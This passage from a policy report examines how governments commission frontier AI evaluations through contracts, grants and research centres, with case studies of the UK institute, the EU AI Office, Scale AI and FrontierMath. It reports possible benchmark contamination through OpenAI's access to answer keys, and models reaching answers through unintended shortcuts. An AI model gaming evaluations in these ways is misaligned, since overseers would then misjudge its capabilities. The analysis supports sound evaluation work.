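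The agencies must also set a threshold. A model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order doesn't define. The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The wording doesn't make it entirely clear whether the director sets the threshold, judges particular models, or does both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both, and objects that the same person would write the standard and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes.

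A company can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Because 30 days is the maximum, a company that offered three would still comply. TechTarget reported that an earlier draft gave the government 90 days.

The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval, so a company is free to release a model that crosses the threshold, but it might hesitate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Businesses with government contracts may also feel obliged to take part.

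There are good reasons to keep the tasks secret. Published attack problems could help attackers and would soon end up in training data. If the threshold were public, a company could adjust its model until it scored just below the threshold.

But outside readers catch errors and can judge how much a result means. When the first version of Mythos Preview failed "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, the UK institute explained that the model had got stuck among the ordinary office computers on the network, so readers could see that the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. If the NSA's test had the same flaw, the model might simply count as below the threshold. Even the company that made it might not find out why, because the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate".

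A government can also keep only part of an evaluation secret. NIST keeps AITE's data private but plans to publish the scores, and the UK institute publishes trends from biology questions that it never releases. The NSA could publish how many tasks its test contains, how human experts did on them and how often the scoring goes wrong, without revealing the tasks. Reviewers with security clearance could check the rest. The Federation of American Scientists proposes federally funded research centres for that job.

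Whoever builds the test will also need money, but the order provides no new funding and relies on existing budgets. The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear which organisations should do the technical work. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would give spies and criminals a new target.

### In time or too late

The UK institute already had "The Last Ones" ready when it needed to test Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, and the institute, which had tested it before deployment, published its results the same month. It could compare them with older models' scores on the same network, so readers could see how large the improvement was.

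Having the range ready also made a quick joint test possible. British and American government evaluators used the range to test Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and the model completed the attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot later released the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it on their own computers. Testing before release is especially useful for such models because a company can't recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

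But tests also quickly become too easy. By May 2026 a model had completed both of the institute's simulated networks. Its separate set of shorter hacking tasks has only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The institute limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens partly because, without the limit, models succeed so often that it can't calculate how long a task they can handle. It is now building harder networks with active defences.

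In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the newest models have since exceeded that trend. Even at the February rate, a test would need tasks about six times as long as those models can finish today to stay useful for a year. Experts would then have to spend days on a single task to provide a human comparison. Every evaluation builder faces this problem, but a government with a fixed yearly budget may find it especially hard to respond.

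The American benchmark was scheduled late. The executive order set a deadline of August 1, 2026, nearly four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model that had done much to unsettle the administration's hands-off policy. Once the benchmark exists, a 30-day access period should be long enough for most testing. The UK institute allows one or two weeks for tests that include some manual work by experts, and several weeks for the most thorough ones.

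A government's speed also matters less to the public if it doesn't publish the results. CAISI continued testing after June 2026, so officials may have had timely warnings about new models. A hospital or water company that relied on CAISI's public reports would not have seen those warnings.

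## What changes when a government builds evaluations with contractors?

A government that has no virologists on its staff can hire some for the length of a project. It writes a specification of the tests it needs, buys the expertise through a tender or an agreement, decides how much of its own information the contractor may see, and comments on drafts. When the work meets the specification, the government accepts it and, if the contract gives it the rights, owns the result. The government keeps the main design decisions, but it has to write the specification before it has hired the experts who could advise on what to include.

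### Buying chemistry and biology tests

The UK AI Security Institute has bought a good deal of its chemistry and biology testing from contractors. DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024), a call for bids dated August 13, gave firms a month to reply. Deloitte beat two other bidders and signed a 12-month, £950,000 contract on February 10, 2025, with an option to extend it by six months.

According to DSIT's award notice, *AISI ChemBio* (2025), Deloitte had to write questions or tasks, draw up marking guides, and supply experts to set a human baseline and mark answers by hand. It also had to support AISI's human uplift studies. A subcontractor was likely to receive about 9% of the contract, for laboratory work.

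The UK institute agreed to give detailed guidance on each item, which makes oversight easier than with a grant. Its staff can send back an ambiguous question before accepting it, whereas a grant recipient is free to ignore the same advice. But someone in government has to notice the ambiguity. The institute probably has the technical staff to do that. A ministry that hires a contractor because it has no biologists will be approving questions it doesn't understand.

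The contract should also settle who owns the questions. A contractor that keeps the rights could sell the same set to an AI company, which could then train a model on it.

Secrecy limits which contractors a government can use, but the British call for bids limited all the institute's biological research to peaceful applications. That restriction probably saves time on clearances and reduces the risk of a leak.

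Even so, six months passed between the call for bids and the signing of the contract, and Deloitte had yet to write a question. That delay would matter a lot in a faster-moving field such as hacking. At the rate the institute estimated in February 2026, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete would grow by a factor of about 2.4 in six months, so a specification could be out of date before the contractor started.

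A government can buy evaluations more quickly by using a list of approved suppliers. DSIT did this for work on hacking and on models acting autonomously, so it didn't have to advertise publicly. It still received 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) names the winner as Rethink Priorities UK, part of a research nonprofit. Quality counted for 70% of the decision, price for 20% and social value for 10%. The contract was worth £5 million, twice DSIT's initial estimate, but it isn't clear from the notice whether the amount of work or the price increased.

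DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024) shows that Faculty, a London AI firm, began work on a smaller contract for modelling threats to AI safeguards eight weeks after the deadline for bids. Deloitte began five months after the deadline for its contract.

| Contractor | Work for the UK institute | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities UK | Research and evaluations on hacking and autonomy | £5,000,000 |
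| Deloitte | Chemistry and biology questions, marking, baselines and support for uplift studies | £950,000 |
| Deloitte | An earlier suite of automated chemistry and biology benchmarks | £400,000 |
| RAND Europe | Methods for monitoring AI risks in critical infrastructure | £348,959 |
| Faculty | Models of threats to AI safeguards | £298,630 |
| FutureHouse | Biology tests in which the model uses tools | £235,084 |
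| SaferAI | A review of the institute's own risk assessment methods | £63,543 |

Together these contracts are worth about £7.3 million, roughly a ninth of the £66 million the institute gets in a year. Some of that money paid for work other than tests. For instance, RAND Europe's job, described in DSIT's *CNI Monitoring*, is to help departments and regulators spot risks as AI spreads through essential services. The contracts suggest that the institute uses outsiders to add to its own work building evaluations rather than replace it.

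Buying without competition is quickest, but it leaves the government with the least bargaining power. When the institute wanted biology tests with tools in January 2024, DSIT (2024) recorded that only FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, could supply them "owing to technical reasons". If that was true, the government couldn't get a rival quote, and it may have nobody else to turn to when the tests need updating. Repeat business can create a milder version of the problem, because a firm that knows how a customer scores bids has an advantage in the next competition. Deloitte, for example, had already won the institute's earlier benchmarking contract, according to DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024).

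### Six European contracts

The European Commission relies on contractors for more of the process. Its AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and can evaluate those models. The Commission can ask a company to reduce a model's risks or restrict its availability. In 2025 the office sought outside help with the technical work.

The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* valued the tender at €9.08 million. The Commission divided it into six contracts, or lots. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and four cover cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, harmful manipulation, and "sociotechnical" risks to society. The sixth pays for software and cloud infrastructure to test models that act as agents. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on LessWrong, lists €1.8 million each for the CBRN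 and loss-of-control lots and €2 million for cyberattacks, which leaves about €3.5 million for the other three.

Under the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, contractors in the first five lots will run workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, specific scenarios and thresholds. They will then build new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission", fit existing public tests into the same framework, and write a standard procedure for assessing and reporting risk. The Commission can also order uplift studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to misbehave. The contractors will also give regular briefings on new models and incidents. The amount of each kind of work varies by lot.

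Thresholds need the closest supervision. If a contractor helps decide which score is alarming, its judgment could contribute to a decision to restrict a product across the EU. The AI Office takes part in the workshops and keeps the legal power, so it can overrule a contractor, and it has some staff who could do so competently. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that more than 40 people work in the office's AI safety unit, mostly with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Their expertise should help with the cyberattack lot, but it's less reassuring for nuclear or biological work.

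The European Commission had rules for general-purpose AI models well before it had contractors to help it test them. Some of the AI Act's rules began to apply on August 2, 2025. Bids for the testing work were due on August 25, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, and the winners of the CBRN lot announced their selection in February 2026.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the CBRN consortium. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists SecureBio and SaferAI as partners, with three subcontractors for threat modelling, knowledge of CBRN threats, and engineering. The work will last three years, so the six organisations will share about €600,000 a year if the contract is worth the full €1.8 million. The UK institute agreed to pay Deloitte £950,000 for one year of chemistry and biology work. The two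 jobs differ, so the Commission isn't necessarily getting better value, and it may get fewer new tests than the long list of tasks implies.

A government can save money by reusing existing tests. SecureBio (2026) plans to bring established tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test into the Commission's framework, then build custom ones where those leave gaps. AI companies already know the established tests and report results on them, so they lack the surprise of a private test. But the Commission can use them to compare a new model with many older ones on the first day.

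For sociotechnical risks, the Commission chose Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had already helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose models. That experience should shorten the learning period, but the firm will now help build the tests used to enforce rules it helped prepare.

Governments in different countries often hire the same specialists. SecureBio had an earlier evaluation contract with the US testing centre. DSIT (2025) also paid SaferAI, the Paris nonprofit in the CBRN consortium, to review the UK institute's risk assessment methods, again without competition. This is probably because few people can do the work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts at a workshop on risk models considered specialists scarce, and people who also understood AI development scarcer still. Some of the paper's authors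 work at SaferAI and have direct experience of the hiring problem. As a result of this overlap, two governments can commission tests separately and still get the same blind spots, because they hired the same people.

### Scale AI, before and after Meta

In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute made an agreement with Scale AI, a San Francisco company that mainly provides training data for AI. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* describes Scale as the first third-party evaluator authorised to assess models on the institute's behalf. The institute and Scale would develop the criteria together, with Scale's research arm leading the company's side of the work. The tests would cover areas such as mathematics, reasoning and coding.

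The arrangement would let smaller model makers take voluntary tests that had previously involved only large companies. Each participant could test its model once and then choose whether to share the results with government institutes. So the US government could help design a test and lend its name to the evaluator without ever seeing a bad score. A procurement contract would normally require the contractor to give the government its findings.

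Fifteen months later, Scale AI published its own account of the partnership, *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026). In it, the company says it builds the benchmarks and runs the technical tests, while the government contributes subject experts and interprets the results for policy. The account mentions similar arrangements with Britain and South Korea, but it doesn't name any test that came out of the American agreement or give any results.

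Scale also argues that the US government still lacks a standing, independent ability to evaluate models, despite an agreement that was supposed to open a new channel for testing. It adds that general tests of ability can't show whether a model would help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid. This is a fair criticism of mathematics and coding tests. Scale recommends that the government define the risks it cares about and commission third parties to build the tests before a crisis. Scale would bid for such work, so it has an obvious reason to recommend this, but its advice to start early is sound.

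By then, Meta owned 49% of Scale. It had paid about $14 billion for the stake in June 2025, four months after the agreement. The shares carried no voting rights, but Meta also hired Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its own AI work. Meta trains models that one would expect a US government test to cover.

Meta has no votes in Scale, so it can't simply order the company to make a test easier. But Scale's staff know that their largest investor would benefit from a good score for its own model and a bad one for a rival's. Questions could leak to Meta, deliberately or by accident, and end up in training data. Rivals may also hesitate to give Scale an unreleased model, so even a fair test could fail because the companies it was meant for stayed away. Scale's 2026 account criticises the government's dependence on AI companies for information about risk, using Anthropic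 and OpenAI as examples, and doesn't mention Meta.

No check at signing would have caught this, because the stake didn't exist yet. A government that wants protection has to write it into the contract, for example by requiring the contractor to report any investment from an AI company and reserving the right to cancel.

### Research centres that can't take the companies' money

A possible solution is to use contractors that aren't allowed to work for AI companies. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal by Mingyan (Iris) Liu to bring federally funded research and development centres into the classified cyber testing that Executive Order 14409 requires. Universities or nonprofits usually run these centres, and a government agency sponsors each one. Liu suggests four centres with experience of classified or cybersecurity work, run by MITRE, the Institute for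 Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University.

The sponsoring agreements restrict how much outside work a centre can accept, stop it competing with private industry and require it to disclose its activities fully to its sponsor. A centre therefore can't depend on fees from a company whose model it tests, and it won't lose a client by reporting a harsh result.

The centres do depend on the government. All four have Defense Department sponsors, and the NSA, whose director would make the final decision about each model, is part of that department. A centre that said the NSA's benchmark was badly designed would be criticising part of the organisation that pays it. Liu concedes that the centres aren't perfectly insulated. She also acknowledges that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has criticised weak oversight, contracts without competition, and missions that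 expand over time.

The proposal would leave federal agencies in charge of writing the benchmarks and setting the threshold. A centre would test each model in a secure environment, report that it exceeds the threshold, that it doesn't, or that the result is undetermined, and describe the method and its limits. This would catch mistakes in running a test. People who run tests often discover broken tasks, but the plan doesn't oblige the agencies to fix them. To check the standard, a centre would need the job of reviewing the tasks and the reasoning behind the threshold before it received any models.

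The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), which reprints the proposal in full, includes Liu's estimate of the cost:

- $30 million to $75 million in the first year, for facilities, hiring and computing
- $20 million to $50 million in each later year
- 38 to 58 staff-years of technical work annually, enough for about 15 to 30 evaluations at the start

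Liu presents these as rough planning figures that the Defense Department and the centres would have to replace with a formal estimate. The staffing would use less than 1% of the 6,053 staff-years that Congress allows the department's centres. The money is harder to find than the staff. At the later yearly rate, each evaluation would cost roughly $1.5 million, excluding the cost of building the benchmark.

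The first year of Liu's plan would cost at least twice the whole budget of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. *Check Before Launch*, from the Washington think tank Third Way, puts that budget at $15 million, while the Associated Press reported $10 million. Liu passes over CAISI partly because it has too little money to do the work within 30 days, but the money for her plan could solve that problem. Her better argument is that the order keeps authority among national security agencies, and CAISI isn't one, though its agreements with AI companies already allow classified testing.

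Liu expects extra coordination between agencies but doesn't estimate how much. Before the NSA director decided, the Defense Department would have to issue a task order, the company would have to give the centre access, and the centre would have to finish its tests and write a classified report. The government gets the model for 30 days at most. Existing sponsoring agreements would spare the government a six-month tender like Deloitte's. Thirty days looks feasible for most tests if the department prepared the paperwork and computers in advance, but not if every new model required a new negotiation.

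The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes an arrangement closer to joint building, in which a new research centre under the Commerce Department would develop evaluation methods and benchmarks itself. The centre could recruit from the same pool as industry while staying independent of commercial interests. Setting up a new laboratory would take longer than giving work to an existing one, so this is a plan for later generations of models.

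### What a contract could require

The main objection to contractors is that many of the best ones also sell services to AI companies. Scale has worked with leading model builders since 2023. SecureBio built long virology tasks with Anthropic and will now build biological tests for the Commission, which may have to use them on Anthropic's models. Such a contractor might avoid writing a test that embarrasses a client. It might also reuse ideas from a company's private tests in the government's tests, which would give that company a head start.

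There is no evidence in these cases that a contractor softened a test. Testing models for AI companies also gives people practice at elicitation, and a ban on all commercial clients would exclude much of this experience.

Full exclusivity would also be expensive. The six organisations in the Commission's CBRN consortium will each get about €100,000 a year on average, which might pay for one or two specialists. Few of them would give up their other clients for that. The American research centres accept restrictions on outside work because the government gives them far more funding. Full exclusivity is therefore realistic for a few institutions that a government is willing to support permanently, and it is probably worth the price where the tests are classified.

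For other contractors, the restriction could apply to individual people and particular models. Someone who writes the Commission's questions could agree not to advise any company whose models will be tested on them, during the contract and for perhaps a year afterwards. A large consultancy could manage this easily, but a nonprofit with three virologists might have to choose between customers.

Disclosure would take little extra work, because the British award notices already record how many firms bid and whether the winner is a small business. They could also list the winner's AI-company clients, investors and approximate income from each. Disclosure wouldn't remove a conflict of interest, but the government could respond by assigning the work differently or having a second contractor check the scoring, and outsiders could take the conflict into account when judging the result.

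A government needs a way to enforce such rules. The right to cancel a contract is little help if only the contractor understands the test, as might have happened with FutureHouse. A government can guard against this by collecting the questions, marking guides, expert answers and code as the work proceeds, and by having its own staff run the test at least once before the contractor leaves.

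## What do grants to third parties produce, and who controls the result?

A contractor builds what the government specifies, whereas a grant funder usually names only a field, such as biosecurity or computer hacking, and chooses the applicants it finds most promising. The recipient picks the method, owns the finished evaluation and usually publishes it, and the funder may not see the questions until then.

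That freedom is useful when nobody knows the best way to test for a danger, because a funder can pay three groups to try different methods and then compare the results. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments offer academics money and computing power for this work, and fund some projects through fast grants. They also warn that governments could discourage experiments by being too confident and specific about the evaluations they expect.

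A funder can attach conditions that make the arrangement look more like a purchase. For example, OpenAI paid Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, to build a set of very hard maths problems called FrontierMath, and OpenAI owns the original 300 problems.

### Whose money it is

The UK's AI Security Institute pays for the development and upkeep of Inspect Evals, a free collection of evaluations that run on the institute's Inspect software. Most of them come from published research, and outside contributors adapt them to the software. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, report that the collection held more than 70 evaluations after eight months. All three work at Arcadia Impact, a London organisation that created the collection with the institute and Canada's Vector Institute. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient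 Giving, paid for coordinating volunteers.

Coefficient Giving is also Epoch's main donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $47.8 million from the foundation since June 2022, which is 96% of all donations with listed amounts. Most of this is general support, which Epoch can spend on whatever it thinks most useful, including repairs to an old test. Some is for particular projects, such as $70,000 in March 2025 for improvements to FrontierMath. The foundation doesn't own what Epoch builds with general support, but Epoch would struggle to replace the foundation as a donor.

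AI companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also pay Epoch. Epoch says it looks for projects with public results and full editorial independence. It also says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidise its partners. It publishes the amounts of its larger donations but not of its company contracts, so readers can't tell how much of its income comes from companies whose models it tests.

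An evaluator can still publish a poor result for a company that pays it. xAI paid Epoch AI to evaluate its model Grok 4 on FrontierMath and supplied computing credits. The model scored 2% on the hardest problems, and Epoch published the score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement for this work and publishes all results.

FrontierMath has had several funders, with OpenAI paying for much of the work:

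| Work on FrontierMath | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Nat Friedman, a technology investor | Not given |
| The 300 original problems, then a harder set | OpenAI | Not given |
| Improvements, 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $70,000 |
| Pilot for a set of unsolved problems, 2025 | Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder | Not given |
| Checking answers to the unsolved problems, 2026 | OpenAI | Not given |
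| Audit of the data, 2026 | OpenAI | Not given |

### How OpenAI came to own a maths test

More than 60 mathematicians helped Epoch write FrontierMath's original problems, which it kept mostly private so that models couldn't learn the answers from the internet. The work was expensive, and Epoch approached several possible funders before agreeing terms with OpenAI.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out who controls the benchmark. OpenAI owns all 300 problems and can see the solutions to all but a planned set of 50, for which it gets only the questions. Epoch can test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

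FrontierMath falls somewhere between a grant and a commission. Epoch built the test and can publish embarrassing scores, which is the freedom that matters most to readers of the results. But other research groups can't check the questions without permission from a company whose models are ranked by the test.

The agreement also required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing the company's role. Epoch asked before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, but OpenAI didn't agree until just before announcing its o3 model that December. Even then, Epoch didn't explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions. OpenAI said that o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, compared with a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

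A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the arrangement and said that the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement, even after the o3 announcement. Epoch conceded that many of them were unaware. Epoch's contract had allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, so it can't blame OpenAI for that omission.

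By January 21, 2025, the business press had covered the dispute in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025). The economist Paul Romer went further and wrote of "the collapse of Frontier Math". His *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who confirmed that OpenAI had the dataset and said that Epoch hadn't yet verified the 25% score. Romer's criticism of the secrecy was fair, but FrontierMath didn't collapse, and AI companies were still reporting scores on it in September 2026.

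Epoch later ran its own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that o3 came third, behind an o4 model that scored between 15% and 19%. o3 therefore scored well below the 25.2% that OpenAI had announced. The gap doesn't prove cheating because, as Epoch points out, OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computation, and it tested on 180 problems while Epoch used 290. Without Epoch's right to run the test itself, the public would have had only OpenAI's figure.

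In response to the criticism, Epoch promised to tell contributors about company funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both to the public without waiting to be asked. These disclosures would have prevented most of the damage in 2024. A funder that wants credible results should also give up any veto over whether the public learns who paid.

### Did seeing the answers help OpenAI?

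OpenAI could have trained its models on the solutions or used them to choose between versions of a model. Participants in the LessWrong discussion noted that only a verbal agreement prohibited either use, and one argued that a written commitment would expose OpenAI to greater legal risk if someone later showed a breach.

Comparing a model's scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI can see with its scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI can't see gives better evidence than a promise. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* makes this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro. The original problems fall into Tiers 1 to 3, which run from hard undergraduate maths to early doctoral research. OpenAI later paid for a harder set, Tier 4.

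| Problems | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

The gap on Tiers 1 to 3 is what one would expect if OpenAI had used the solutions, but on Tier 4 the model did much better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. Neither difference is statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* found a similar pattern for the older GPT-5 Pro, which solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of them from the set OpenAI couldn't see.

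These results make large-scale cheating unlikely, but they can't rule out a smaller advantage. Only 53 solutions in Tiers 1 to 3 are withheld, so the margin of error on the gap is about ±15 percentage points. OpenAI also has the questions for those 53, so its staff could in principle have worked out some of the answers. The 20 withheld Tier 4 problems are a better check because OpenAI has neither the questions nor the answers, but 20 problems are too few to detect a small advantage.

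It is also reassuring that OpenAI's privileged access to its own test, FrontierMath, did not guarantee it first place. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led every tier, although Anthropic had no access to the private problems.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

Errors in FrontierMath's problems were a more basic flaw than its funding. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Mathematicians then checked the flagged problems, and the corrected version that Epoch released on June 12 addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records 135 corrections and 12 removals, which left 338 problems.

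The errors were small, but they mattered because FrontierMath accepts only one answer to each problem. A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit for it if the answer key is wrong. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems. If all 19 had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a model that solved every problem would have scored 62%.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher after the correction, while their ranking stayed similar. So the old version was decent for comparing models' maths ability, but it was a poor measure of how good each model was. A model's actual ability matters more than its rank when a safety decision depends on the model crossing a threshold.

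*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports that OpenAI was the first to notice the problem, when it found more errors than it had expected while testing its models. Epoch then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious math problems, which mathematicians reviewed one by one.

OpenAI's access to the solutions, which had caused much suspicion, probably helped expose the errors. Few other people could compare a model's working with the answer key, because Epoch had published only 12 of the 350 problems. Publishing more might have exposed the errors sooner, but public problems can have mistakes too. Epoch corrected the wording of one in January 2026, after several models had correctly answered the faulty version.

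Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems, so hiring good people isn't enough to prevent errors. A funder could pay a separate group to solve a random sample from scratch before release. With errors in 42% of the problems, a sample of ten would have had a more than 99% chance of including a faulty one. The group might still have missed the mistake, but one confirmed error would have been a reason to check more problems.

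### Fourteen months from 5% to saturation

Epoch added Tier 4 because models were getting too good at the original problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers each spent several weeks on a small research project and turned the result into a question that a computer could mark. If each project took three weeks, the 50 problems required nearly three years of specialist work.

When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Together, the models had solved three problems, but those solutions relied on assumptions that the models hadn't properly justified. Epoch said on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

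By the GPT-5.4 tests in the first half of 2026, models had solved 20 of the 48 private problems at least once. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems left after the correction (97.6%). It also solved the only problem that no model had solved before. Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning that every problem had at least one AI solution, although no single run had solved them all.

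The correction makes this rise look larger than it was, because the 5% comes from the faulty version and the 97.6% from the corrected one. But even if the errors had lowered the first models' scores as much as possible, the best of them would still have been far below the top, so models did improve quickly.

Models also found ways to get the right answer without doing the intended work. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved one problem with the help of a 2011 paper that the problem's author didn't know about. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem that models solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. Finding an obscure paper is a useful research skill, but it isn't the one the author meant to test. An evaluation builder has to read the model's working to tell the difference, which adds to the cost of running the test.

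METR, which tests how well AI agents work on their own, has a similar problem. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then measures a model's "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, so METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In May 2026 it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR could add longer tasks, but having three people each attempt ten 20-hour tasks would take 600 hours. At $100 an hour, that would be $60,000, excluding the cost of writing the tasks or running a model.

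Grants suit this kind of problem fairly well because a recipient can change its approach without renegotiating a specification. Epoch AI has begun testing models on problems that no mathematician has solved. For one set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, mathematicians propose problems that have resisted serious attempts, and an editorial board judges whether each is interesting enough. Epoch's *About FrontierMath* says that a computer must be able to check any solution, so that nobody has to read every AI-written proof. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the problems.

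*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, introduces another set, with 68 problems chosen from 652 open ones on a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, software that checks every step of a proof. Each of the five models tested had a budget of $300 per problem, so testing one model costs up to $20,400. GPT-6 Astra did best, solving two problems.

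These designs avoid much of the trouble with the original test. Nobody knows the answers, so a funder can't see them in advance and the builder can't record them incorrectly. Outsiders can check a Lean proof without trusting Epoch or its donors, though they should also check that the Lean statement matches the original problem. OpenAI paid for work on verifying answers to Open Problems, so independent mathematicians have good reason to inspect the verification software too.

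The approach works mainly in mathematics. A computer can't confirm that a model's advice would fix a failed virology experiment, and publishing a list of unsolved steps in making a weapon would be reckless. People who build tests on these subjects still need private questions, answer keys and reviewers to check both.

### Keeping 70 evaluations working

A typical research grant pays for a new evaluation and the paper that describes it. The recipient then moves on to other work, the code stops working with newer software, and other people can't reproduce the original score. Inspect Evals exists partly to deal with these problems.

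Its maintainers first decide which evaluations to keep. They prefer tests that researchers cite, that come from a credible source and that are still hard for the best models, and they favour tasks over simple questions and answers. They also try to add evaluations in subjects that the collection covers poorly. Abbas and colleagues say that judging quality takes a lot of work and often requires an expert in the subject.

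Some of the labour comes from volunteer engineers, who work in groups of five to ten for five weeks under one project manager. Each volunteer writes a plan for transferring an evaluation from a paper into the collection, including how to score it and check it. The manager and another volunteer review the plan, then the code. The volunteers also pair up to test each other's versions. This gets engineering work done and trains new people cheaply, but the funder still has to pay for managers and for maintenance after the volunteers leave.

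To check a new version, the maintainers run a leading model on it and compare the score with the one in the original paper. If the scores differ by more than 5%, which is fairly common, they investigate. The original paper often doesn't give the exact model settings, such as the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. Some of the original code also has bugs.

The maintainers ask contributors to run the whole evaluation where possible. To save money, contributors often run a random sample instead, with a limit of $100 or 10 to 20% of the questions. Small samples make the 5% check rather unreliable. If a model gets half the questions right on the full test, its score on a random sample of 100 questions would differ by more than five percentage points about a third of the time, even with a perfect copy of the test. The maintainers would then look for a bug that didn't exist.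 Small samples can also miss rare questions that cause trouble.

Running each question several times helps with a different source of error, because a model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. To decide how many runs they need, the maintainers take 100 random questions and have the model answer each one ten times. They measure how much the model's answers to the same question vary, on average, and how much its average score varies between questions. Repeating each question K times divides the first measure by K. The maintainers increase K until the result is much smaller than the second measure, after which more runs add little.

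For instance, if the variance is 0.10 within questions and 0.15 between them, a single run leaves a lot of noise from the model's inconsistency. Ten runs reduce the within-question variance to 0.01, which is small next to 0.15. But ten runs cost ten times as much, so a project with a $100 limit may have to choose between more questions and more repeats.

Comparing two models doesn't have to cost more. If both answer the same questions, the maintainers can subtract one model's score from the other's on each question and average the differences. This removes much of the variation caused by some questions being harder than others, and usually gives a narrower margin of error than comparing overall scores. Abbas and colleagues criticise leaderboards that give only average scores, because readers may mistake a chance difference for a real one.

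The maintainers chose not to tailor prompts or supporting software to each model. This makes the results more consistent, though they admit it may still favour a model that happens to suit the standard prompt. It also makes the results less useful for judging the most a dangerous model could do, because that requires much more elicitation.

Maintaining a private test involves some of the same work. Epoch's record of changes to FrontierMath includes two updates to Inspect, repairs to the marking software and a tenfold increase in the text a model could process per problem, because newer models kept hitting the limit. Epoch also had trouble connecting to the companies' models. When it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21 of the 290 problems failed repeatedly for technical reasons, and Epoch marked them as wrong. It ran a DeepSeek model through another company's servers to keep the problems secure, but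 those servers failed so often that it tested the model on a sample of only 100 problems. Technical issues like these can change a model's score even though they are unrelated to its ability at maths.

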